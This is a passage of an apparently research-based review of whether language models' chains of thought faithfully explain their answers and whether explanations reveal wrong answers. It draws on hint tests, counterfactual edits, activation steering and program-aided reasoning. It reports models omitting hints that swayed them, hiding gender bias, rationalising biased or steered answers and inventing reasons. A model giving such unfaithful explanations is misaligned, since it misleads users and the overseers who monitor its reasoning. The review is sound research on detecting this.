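How often a reader sees an acknowledgement of the hint also depends on which text they read. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may omit the hint just because they are short.

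The test can also go wrong because a model that wavers between two options might land on the hinted one by chance. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise a subtle cue, so nobody should expect it to mention one it missed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* predicts that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because the failures they look for will disappear. That hasn't happened yet in Young's experiment, where each model switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

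### Editing one fact at a time

Hints are artificial. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at facts that are already part of the question. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

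The method compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' genders or ages. The causal effect (CE) is how much the model's answers change, on average, when another language model edits that concept:

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D_KL(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

Here Y is the model's answer, not the true one, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Swapping the genders raised the first candidate's share from 26% to 70%, which gives a CE of about 0.42 using natural logarithms. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. The EE for gender is 0.

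The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. Suppose the ages had a CE of 0.05 and a mention rate of 67%, and the skills had a CE of 0.10 and a mention rate of 84%. The correlation would be about −0.95, because the explanations leave out the concept that matters most and mention the ones that hardly matter. Real questions often contain too few concepts for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools evidence across similar questions.

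"Walk the Talk? Measuring the Faithfulness of Large Language Model Explanations" tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

The approach assumes that researchers can edit one concept without changing the others, which is doubtful for pairs like age and experience. It also ignores the direction of a concept's effect. If the model wrote that being a man helped a candidate when it actually hurt him, the explanation would still get credit for citing gender.

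### Predicting what the model will do

In the observer test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the observer always knows the model's answer to the original question, so any improvement in predicting the related answer comes from the explanation. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

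An observer who predicts 70% of the answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them gains 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 0.30. The NSG is 1 if the observer predicts every answer correctly with the explanations, and below 0 if the explanations make the predictions worse.

The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, acted as observers. The related questions came from real datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Explanations closed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the gap, depending on the model, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

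The paper describes the best of these results as fixing roughly a third of "incorrect predictions", meaning the observer's incorrect predictions about the model, not the model's own wrong answers. Suppose a model wrongly tells a healthy man that he has heart disease, and gives his chest pain as the deciding factor. An observer might then predict that the model will give the same diagnosis to a slightly older man with the same pain. If it does, the explanation has helped the observer, even if both men are healthy.

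In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which the average doesn't show. In one case, a car had to either go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

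Observers gained more from a model's own explanations than from those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But an explanation can pass the test without describing the computation, as long as the rule it states matches the model's behaviour on similar questions. Omitting an important factor also doesn't lower an explanation's score if none of the related questions changes that factor.

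### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests do not measure faithfulness, because they check only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. One part of a model might produce the answer while another produces a matching explanation, and the outputs would not reveal this. They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test. If the tests all measured one property, we would expect them to agree more.

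Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require edited questions. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input word contributes to an output by hiding random sets of words. CC-SHAP then compares the words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. They say their criticism of other tests also applies to CC-SHAP, which they call a measure of self-consistency.

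One reply is that consistency is the right goal. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) class faithful chains of thought as a form of self-consistency, in which a model's description of its behaviour matches its behaviour on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* likewise starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

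That standard is reasonable for someone who only needs to forecast what a model will do, but it isn't enough for someone who worries that the model has learned to produce explanations that match its answers while computing those answers some other way. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, because the overlap in features they found between answering and reasoning was a weak guide to whether the shared features affected the answer. It also suggests a way to address the objection, because they could test that effect directly.

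Zaman and Srivastava object to hint tests because a missing hint may mean only that the explanation is incomplete. A model performs many computations in parallel, and a short text can't include them all. The researchers tested three small models with three kinds of hint. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint. But some of the chains that left out the hint passed other tests. For one model, at least half of those that the researchers could check with Tutek and colleagues' method contained a step that affected the answer.

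They also measured how often at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. If n sampled chains of thought lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that k random picks include at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate for Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rising rate suggests the explanations are incomplete, and that the rate would stay flat if they were unfaithful.

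This argument is weak, because the formula guarantees a rise whenever some samples mention the hint and others don't. If 10 of 100 samples mention it, the rate is 0.10 for one attempt and about 0.84 for 16. The model still leaves the hint out 90% of the time, and a user normally sees one explanation, not 16. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that these look like genuine unfaithfulness.

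Their analysis of cause and effect is more convincing. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, c the original reasoning, c_h the reasoning written after the hint, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer. They compare two effects, each averaged over questions:

direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the reasoning written without it, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning it led to. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and set of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This means the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence to the answer and wasn't purely post-hoc.

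Whether that makes the reasoning faithful depends on what a reader wants from it. A hiring committee whose chairman has a favourite might write down arguments for that candidate that really do win the vote. The minutes would then accurately record how the committee decided without revealing the favouritism. Someone checking a chain of thought for hidden influences has the same problem, whether we call the text unfaithful or incomplete. Young notes that Meek and colleagues use a separate term, monitorability, for this concern, and found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

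### Whether the answer is right

None of these tests measures whether the model's answer is correct. Young points out that about 6.7% of the answers in one question set's key are wrong. These errors affect accuracy scores but not mention rates, because the mention rate depends only on whether the answer moved to the hinted option and whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

In that experiment, every hint pointed to an option that the key marked as wrong, so all 10,276 switched answers counted as wrong. Claude judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them and failed to in the other 3,115. Sorting the chains of thought into faithful and unfaithful ones would therefore not have helped anyone find an error.

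## Can an unfaithful explanation show that an answer is wrong?

An unfaithful explanation can show that an answer is wrong if it makes claims that a reader can check. Barez and colleagues imagine a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 cm, 12 cm and 13 cm, to which someone has added the incorrect line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies this line as the last step of its reasoning and answers 32 cm. Its explanation is unfaithful because it presents 32 as the result of an addition, when the number came from the added line. A reader can still use the explanation to find the error, because the three sides add up to 30 cm.

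If the statements in an explanation together guarantee the answer, and the answer is wrong, then at least one of the statements is false. This false-premise argument doesn't involve the computation Z, so it works equally well for an exact record of the computation, an excuse that the model wrote afterwards, and the invented publication dates that a separate writer supplied for the coin-tossing system.

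A false statement in an explanation is evidence that the answer is wrong, but not proof. For example, "Whales are fish, and all fish live in water, so whales live in water" starts with a false statement and reaches a true conclusion. The strength of the evidence depends on how often right answers also come with false statements.

The argument also depends on three conditions:

- The explanation must be specific. "The evidence as a whole favours B" says almost nothing that could turn out to be false.
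- It must really support the answer. "Whales live in the sea, so whales are fish" contains only a true statement, because the false one (everything in the sea is a fish) is left unsaid. Reasons that only make an answer likely don't qualify either, since a patient can have a fever and a cough without having flu.
- The reader must be able to check it, either from memory or against a source.

### An experiment from 2022

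Ye and Durrett tested how closely false explanations and wrong answers go together. They used OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, which are now several generations old. They showed each model some worked examples with explanations, then gave it 250 new questions per task. The model wrote its explanation either before or after its answer.

The first task, Synth, was an artificial puzzle. In one example, Tiffany calls Nicholas, Matthew calls Richard, Nicholas is a musician and Richard is a governor, and four similar sentences describe other people. The question is who calls a governor, and the answer is Matthew. The second task, AdvHotpot, included the manga question and others like it. Ye and Durrett chose questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly about half the time. In the third task, e-SNLI, the model read one sentence and had to decide whether a second sentence was true, false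 or neither. For example, the first sentence described a person in black aiming for the last bowling pin, and the second was "The person is a girl."

Explanations did little to improve the accuracy of the older models. On Synth, InstructGPT averaged 54.8% without explanations, 58.5% with the explanation first and 53.6% with the explanation last. Only text-davinci-002 improved substantially, from 72.0% to 86.9% with the explanation first.

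Ye and Durrett then judged the explanations. On Synth they used fixed rules, because the explanations always had the same form, such as "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." An explanation was factual if both halves appeared word for word in the puzzle. It was consistent if it used the verb and the profession from the question, both halves concerned the same person, and the answer given was the person doing the action. Only a right answer can have an explanation that passes both tests, so Synth meets the conditions of the false-premise argument by design.

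For AdvHotpot, they read InstructGPT's explanations by hand. On a shared sample of 100, their judgements of factuality agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). For e-SNLI, they judged only consistency, because the explanations often relied on common sense that couldn't be checked against the text.

### How often a false reason meant a wrong answer

Consider InstructGPT on Synth when it wrote the explanation after the answer. Ye and Durrett report that 54.8% of the answers were right and 51.6% of the explanations were factual. In 89.6% of cases the two agreed, meaning that the answer was right and the explanation factual, or the answer wrong and the explanation not factual. These three percentages are enough to reconstruct the full table:

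1. Out of 250 questions, 137 answers were right, 129 explanations were factual, and the two agreed 224 times. They disagreed 26 times.
2. Adding 137 and 129 gives 266. This sum counts every right answer with a factual explanation twice, and every disagreement once.
3. Subtracting the 26 disagreements leaves 240, so 120 right answers had factual explanations. The other three cells follow from the totals.

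| | Explanation true | Explanation false | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer right | 120 | 17 | 137 |
| Answer wrong | 9 | 104 | 113 |
| Total | 129 | 121 | 250 |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 7% | 86% | 45% |

A reader who knew only that the model was right 54.8% of the time would have had 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer was right. Learning whether the explanation was true would have removed about 0.52 of those bits.

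The consistency figures show that the false-premise argument explains this pattern. The same method gives 104 wrong answers with explanations that supported them and 9 with explanations that didn't. An explanation that supports a wrong answer must contain a false statement, and the table has exactly 104 wrong answers with false explanations. The other 9 had true explanations that didn't support the answer. A reader who checked both truth and support would therefore have caught all 113 wrong answers, but would also have doubted between 17 and 20 right ones.

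This reader would have done much of the work of solving the puzzle, but with less searching, because the explanation pointed to two of the eight sentences. Ye and Durrett automated the truth check and applied it to InstructGPT's five most likely answers, accepting the first one with a true explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The other models showed the same pattern on Synth when they wrote the explanation last. Answers with false explanations were wrong 77% of the time for GPT-3, 91% for OPT and about 93% for text-davinci-002. With true explanations, the figures were 21%, 43% and about 3%.

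None of these percentages would carry over to a system that makes fewer mistakes. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, h the share of wrong answers with a false explanation, and q the share of right answers with one. Then:

P(wrong | false explanation) = e·h / (e·h + (1 − e)·q)

For InstructGPT, e was 0.452, h was 0.92 and q was 0.124, which gives 86%. If the model had been wrong only 10% of the time, with h and q unchanged, the result would be about 45%, so a false explanation would more often accompany a right answer than a wrong one. But better models may also write fewer false explanations for their right answers. For text-davinci-002, q was only about 0.015, so a false explanation was a strong warning even though the model was wrong only 18% of the time.

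### Does it matter which comes first?

On Synth, InstructGPT's explanations revealed much less about whether its answers were wrong when it wrote them before the answer. About 65% of answers with false explanations were wrong, compared with 33% of answers with true ones. But on AdvHotpot, explanations written first were slightly more revealing. The last column of this table gives the error-predictive value for a reader who knows the model's accuracy and learns whether the explanation is true.

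| Task and position of the explanation | Wrong if explanation false | Wrong if explanation true | Wrong answers with a false explanation | Value (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synth, after the answer | 86% | 7% | 104 of 113 | 0.52 |
| Synth, before the answer | 65% | 33% | 44 of 104 | 0.06 |
| AdvHotpot, after the answer | 88% | 27% | 68 of 115 | 0.25 |
| AdvHotpot, before the answer | 94% | 24% | 48 of 95 | 0.26 |

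The weak result on Synth seems to come from explanations that failed to support the answer. Ye (2023), in *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gives an example in which the question is who helps a farmer. The model wrote that Jessica is a farmer and that Christopher helps Kelly, and answered Christopher. Both statements are true, but Kelly is a chef. When InstructGPT wrote its explanations first, about 57 of its 104 wrong answers followed explanations that didn't support them, compared with 9 of 113 when it wrote them last. (The published percentages for explanations written first disagree with one another by about three answers.)

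A change of format supports this reading. Ye and Durrett reversed the two halves of the explanation, so that it ran "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student." InstructGPT's explanations then supported its answers 97.6% of the time even when it wrote them first, and their truth matched the correctness of the answer in 97.2% of cases. With the explanation last, the match was 98.4%. So once the explanations supported the answers, the order hardly affected the match. However, accuracy with the explanation first averaged 50.6%, compared with 58.5% for the original format.

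On AdvHotpot, about a quarter of the answers that came with a true explanation were wrong in either order, so a true explanation was weak reassurance. In one case the model was asked where a basketball player's team was based, and it answered "Cheshire Phoenix". It explained that the player plays for the Cheshire Phoenix and that the team is based in Ellesmere Port. Both statements were true, and the second contained the right answer. A reader could easily have caught the error by comparing the explanation with the question, but not by checking the facts alone.

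### Beyond the confidence score

To see whether explanations reveal more than the model's confidence score does, Ye and Durrett compared the two small linear models mentioned earlier. If p is the list of probabilities the model gives each possible answer and v is a score for the explanation, the two versions are:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W·p + b)

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W·[p; v] + b)

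W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. With 128 labelled examples on e-SNLI, adding the explanation score to the probabilities raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.5%. With only 32 examples, adding it did not help (64.4% without the score and 64.2% with it). Accuracy varied by one to two points between sets of training examples, so a gain of three points is modest.

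This gain also probably doesn't come from exposing false statements. The score v was the share of the explanation's words that also appeared in the first sentence of the pair. In the bowling example, "not every person is a girl" is a good explanation, but only two of its six words, "person" and "a", appear in the sentence about bowling, so it would get a low score despite being true. The e-SNLI result shows that explanations contained some information the probabilities lacked, but not what that information was.

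The AdvHotpot score came closer to checking truth. It matched each sentence of the explanation to the paragraph that shared the most words with it, calculated the fraction of the sentence's words found there, and kept the lowest fraction. With 64 labelled examples, this raised the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered from 64.4 to 68.8. The measure was still crude. In the manga explanation, "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters" shares three of its five words with the right paragraph, and the correct "24 chapters" would share four. A person who knew what to look for would give the number far more weight.

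### Were the explanations unfaithful?

An explanation that InstructGPT wrote after its answer couldn't have caused that answer, but it could still have described the cause correctly. In the puzzle about the governor, InstructGPT answered "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas," but Nicholas is a musician. As in the manga case, mistaking Nicholas for a governor may have led the model to the wrong answer, or the model may have chosen Tiffany first and then called Nicholas a governor to fit that choice. The numbers in the tables above would be the same in both cases.

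Ye and Durrett show that a reader can use an explanation to find errors without knowing whether it is faithful. They didn't measure faithfulness, so we can't tell from their results how many of the explanations that revealed errors were unfaithful.

Experiments provide stronger evidence about unfaithful explanations when researchers know more about what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a cosine of 0.8, and arrived at 4. A trace of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because that value leads to 4. The derivation is unfaithful, but a reader could check the cosine with a calculator. If 4 is wrong, the cosine or another step must also be wrong.

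Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, forced wrong answers on a larger scale. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, then took the difference between the average activity before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. On most tasks, the direction of this difference predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. They then took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed its activity along that direction, towards the wrong answer, while it wrote.

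In one case about Lionel Messi, the model first gave a true reason and the right answer. With the added push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer. The push at least partly caused the change, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

GPT-5-mini, another language model, judged whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the answer followed from it. Cox and colleagues report the results for a random sample of 200 wrong answers:

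| | Answer follows from the reasoning | Answer doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All statements true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one statement false | 47 | 108 |

If the false-premise argument is right, the top-left cell should be empty, but it has five of the 200 cases. In the other 195, the reasoning contained a false statement, a conclusion that didn't follow, or both. Cox and colleagues attribute the five to mistakes by the judge, and a second run of the same judge found only two such cases.

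These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary reader would notice, because the judge was given the right answer. The sample also contained only wrong answers, so we can't use it to estimate how often right answers come with faulty reasoning (q in the formula above). Many of the 108 cases in the bottom-right cell may have little to do with rationalisation, because strong pushes damaged the models' writing in general. One output included the nonsense word "choyevness". When Cox and colleagues tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the push changed few answers.

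### Plausible arguments for biased answers

Turpin and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence that unfaithful reasoning can mislead. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the favoured option was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Without worked examples, reasoning step by step could make the models more susceptible to bias than answering directly.

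Barez and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "actively misleading", and it certainly misleads anyone who wants to know why the model chose its answer. But the false-premise argument still applies to a biased answer. If the answer is wrong and the reasoning really supports it, the reasoning contains a false statement. The 36% figure measures how much the bias changed the answers, not how often a careful reader would have spotted the mistakes. Turpin and colleagues did find that some of the arguments were very plausible, for example because they exploited ambiguity in the question.

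Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalised answers without planting any bias. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it passed three tests:

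- The model was much more accurate on one question than on the other, by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was one where that leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%.

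Most of these cases fit the false-premise argument well. For the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs were ones in which the model changed the facts it stated but kept the same line of argument. It might give one release date for a film when asked whether the film came out before another, and a different date when asked the reverse. At least one of those dates is false, and a reader could check by looking up the film's release date. Even a reader who knows nothing about films could ask both questions and notice that the dates differ.

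In a median of 18% of the pairs, the model kept the facts the same and changed the argument. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. The second explanation puts both places on the right continents, so a reader who looked up their locations would still have to notice that the claim about "south" is wrong.

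Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what causes these patterns. The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might determine the answer. If so, a chain of thought with a false date could be faithful, because the model may have recalled that date and based its answer on it. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because their probes found traces of the bias before the reasoning began. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need to settle this, because the false date is evidence against the answer either way.

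More reasoning didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments) for thinking, it failed to commit to an answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, but the model sometimes invented reasons for a definite answer. An invented reason is a less obvious warning than a refusal because the reader has to check it to notice the problem.

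In the same paper, Arcuschin and colleagues also examine flawed reasoning behind right answers. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it showed none.

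A reader who rejected every answer with a gap like this would have rejected correct answers. The experiment can't show how often such a rejection would be a mistake, because it left out wrong answers, which may have contained even more gaps. It does show that q can be well above zero when a model is good at guessing the result but bad at proving it. Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers.

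Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. Finding a false statement takes only one successful check, but certifying an answer means checking every statement and every step, including the unstated ones, which readers rarely manage. Logically, though, a false statement doesn't disprove an answer, while true statements that guarantee an answer do prove it. The AdvHotpot figures fit this conclusion, because 88% to 94% of the answers with a false explanation were wrong, but so were about a quarter of those with a true one.

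### When the false statement is hard to find

When a question is ambiguous, an explanation can be true under one reading and wrong under another. Cox and colleagues asked a model whether "telling on people" is appropriate. The expected answer was no, but after the push the model answered yes, explaining that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and helps to protect others. The judge objected that whistleblowing means reporting serious wrongdoing, not minor matters. The objection is fair, but a reader thinking of fraud might accept the whole explanation. No source can settle the dispute, because it is about what the question means.

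Ambiguous questions can also make answers look wrong when they aren't. In earlier versions of their work, Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful pairs 3.2% to 19.6% of the time. After they removed questions with more than one sensible reading, over several rounds, the range fell to 0.04% to 13.5%.

Vague explanations are also hard to fault, simply because they claim so little. If the model had answered the Putnam problem with only the sentence about careful examination, there would have been no failed example to count against it. A reader could still distrust an answer given without reasons, but that distrust would apply equally to every vague explanation, so it wouldn't help separate wrong answers from right ones.

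Selective explanations are harder to deal with, because every statement in them can be specific and true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways that language models mislead people, includes arguments that sound valid but stress the considerations on one side and play down those on the other. It also includes omissions, such as leaving out an assumption or not mentioning where the reasoning is weak. Suppose a model recommends a flat because it is cheap, quiet and close to the station, but doesn't mention that the lease ends in three months. All three reasons are true, but they don't guarantee that the recommendation is good, so the false-premise argument doesn't apply. The reader would need to know what was left out, and can't learn that from the explanation.

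Newer models also give true reasons that didn't drive their choices. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a method for finding such cases without planting hints, by changing a question and checking whether the answer changes. On a reasoning model, the method found many more examples of unfaithful reasoning. In one, the chain of thought attributed a choice to a show's fame: "Phineas and Ferb was a big hit, so that's a good one". The show really was a hit, so checking that statement would reveal nothing about the choice. The method also found cases where the model's reasoning left out important parts of its decision.

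Finally, a false statement is no use to a reader who can't recognise it as false. Users who ask a model for the latitude of a salt flat or the release date of an obscure film usually don't know the answer themselves. Other models could check some of these statements. *CLEAR-3K* (2025), a test of whether models can tell if one statement explains another, suggests they would be better at catching falsehoods than irrelevance. It reports that when either statement was false, Qwen3-14B correctly rejected the explanation 94% of the time and Qwen3-32B 90%. The models had more trouble when both statements were true and they had to decide whether one explained the other.

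The high scores call for caution because "no" is the right response whenever one of the statements is false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The tiny Llama3-1B scored 93%, perhaps more because it tends to say "no" than because it can spot false statements. An automated checker with the same tendency would flag most wrong answers but also many right ones.

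## Can a faithful explanation fail to show that an answer is wrong?

Yes, an explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong answer without giving the reader any reason to doubt that answer. This can happen in at least four ways.

### Four ways to miss an error

A system may follow the same procedure for its right answers and its wrong ones. Suppose a program forms the past tense of English verbs by adding "-ed", and explains every answer by stating that rule. The program does nothing else, so the explanation is completely faithful. But the explanation is the same for "walked" and "goed", so someone learning English can't use it to tell which answer is wrong. A fluent speaker would know that "goed" is wrong, but from the answer alone. The lender's income rule failed in the same way.

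A model may also rely on a false belief that the reader shares. Suppose someone asks whether Napoleon was shorter than the average Frenchman of his time, and the model answers yes because he was only 5 feet 2 inches tall. The model did use that figure, but it is in old French units, which were longer than English ones. Napoleon was about 5 feet 6 inches in English units, slightly above average. A historian would catch the mistake, but a reader who believes the same story would become more confident in the wrong answer and would doubt a model that got Napoleon's height right.

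Sometimes the cause of the error lies outside the input. Suppose a journey planner recommends the 8:15 and explains that it is the earliest train in the timetable that arrives before 9:30. The explanation is true and describes exactly how the planner chose, but the railway cancelled the 8:15 this morning. A better verb program could have listed "go" as an exception, but no planner that uses only the timetable could have accounted for the cancellation. The planner's explanation can't reveal the cancellation either, by the proof about ideal readers.

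Finally, an explanation can be complete but too hard for the reader to evaluate. Suppose a chess program recommends giving up a rook and prints all ten million positions it examined, with a score for each. The program wrongly scored one drawn ending as a win, which made the move look good. The printout contains the error, but a person checking one position per second would need about 116 days to get through it.

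### When a program computes the answer

The clearest experiments on this question use systems whose explanations are faithful by design. In 2023, several groups had a language model write out formal steps and then used ordinary software to compute the answer from those steps.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary chains of thought, which is that the answer need not follow from the steps. In one of their examples, John sells some of his 13 Lego sets for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each, and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has. The model worked out that 13 sets would bring in $195 and that the games cost $160, added $5 to $195 to get $200, and then answered 0. None of the steps leads to 0. (John needed $165, so he sold 11 sets and kept two.)

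In Lyu and colleagues' method, a language model first translates the question into a program with comments in ordinary English, and then an interpreter or another solver runs the program and returns the answer. One of their example questions is whether an apple would sink in water. The program, written in the logic programming language Datalog, gives an apple a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1. It returns "yes" only if the apple is denser than the water, so the answer is "no".

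The steps determine the answer, because the interpreter receives nothing else. If the model had written 1.2 instead of 0.75, the answer would have been "yes", and the program would have explained it just as faithfully. Lyu and colleagues note that the method can reveal the reasoning behind both correct and wrong answers. A reader who has seen apples float would reject the 1.2, but few readers know the density of a quince, so they probably wouldn't notice a wrong figure for it.

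The English comments make the programs easier to follow for people who don't code, but the interpreter ignores them. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues didn't require the comments to agree with the code. Suppose a comment correctly gives the number of cars arriving at a car park as 2, but the code sets it to 3. Someone who can read only the comments would miss the mistake.

With OpenAI's Codex, the method was more accurate than ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten sets of questions, with relative gains of 3.4% on planning tasks and 21.4% on questions about family relationships. But preventing some errors doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to spot.

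### Programs that ran and were wrong

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for logic problems. A language model translates the problem into formulas, a solver draws the conclusion, and a final step turns the solver's output into an ordinary answer. The solver follows fixed rules, so nearly all the errors come from the translation. In one case, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote that Dan ranked higher than Eve. In another, it wrote a formula about wild turkeys that was fine by itself but didn't connect with the formulas after it.

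Some bad translations are easy to detect because the solver can't run them, but others run normally and produce a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues report how often GPT-4's formulas ran and how often the answer was right when they did. The last column of this table is the share of formulas that ran multiplied by the share of those that gave a wrong answer.

| Type of question | Formulas ran | Right when they ran | Ran but wrong (share of all questions) |
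| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial true-or-false puzzles (PrOntoQA) | 100.0% | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| Artificial deduction puzzles (ProofWriter) | 99.0% | 79.6% | 20.2% |
| Logic problems written by experts (FOLIO) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 15.7% |
| Putting objects in order (LogicalDeduction) | 100.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Law school admission test (AR-LSAT) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 13.0% |

For between 12% and 20% of the questions, Logic-LM gave a wrong answer that followed correctly from its formal steps. The law school figure looks low only because two-thirds of the formulas didn't run. For those questions, Logic-LM fell back on an ordinary chain of thought, so most of its law school answers had no guarantee of faithfulness.

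Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so that it could revise its formulas. On the law school questions, this raised the share of formulas that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, while accuracy among them fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. These figures imply that about 3.8 of the additional 7.2 points were right answers and 3.4 were wrong ones, though the split is rough because it covers only about 17 questions. Nearly half of the apparent repairs therefore replaced a visible failure with a wrong answer that looked normal. Pan and colleagues explain that the error messages help the model write valid formulas, but valid formulas don't necessarily represent the problem correctly.

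### Stopping when the formulas don't make sense

A solver can also detect some bad translations that run. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, had a language model list the facts of a problem as formulas without planning how to solve it. A solver then looked for an answer a such that:

for all values of V: if Φ is true, then Q = a

Φ is the list of formulas, V is the set of variables in them, and Q is the quantity the question asks about. The value a counts as the answer only if the formulas allow no other value for Q.

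Suppose Alex and Stan caught 35 fish between them, and Alex caught 5 more than Stan. The question is how many Alex caught, and the right answer is 20. Let A be Alex's catch and S be Stan's.

| Formulas the model writes | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A + S = 35, A = S + 5 | 20, which is right |
| A + S = 35 | several solutions, so the system gives no answer |
| A + S = 35, A = S + 5, S = A + 5 | no solution, so the system gives no answer |
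| A + S = 35, S = A + 5 | 15, which is wrong |

In the last row, the model has swapped Alex and Stan, but the formulas still have exactly one solution. The solver can't detect the mistake because it isn't given the original question.

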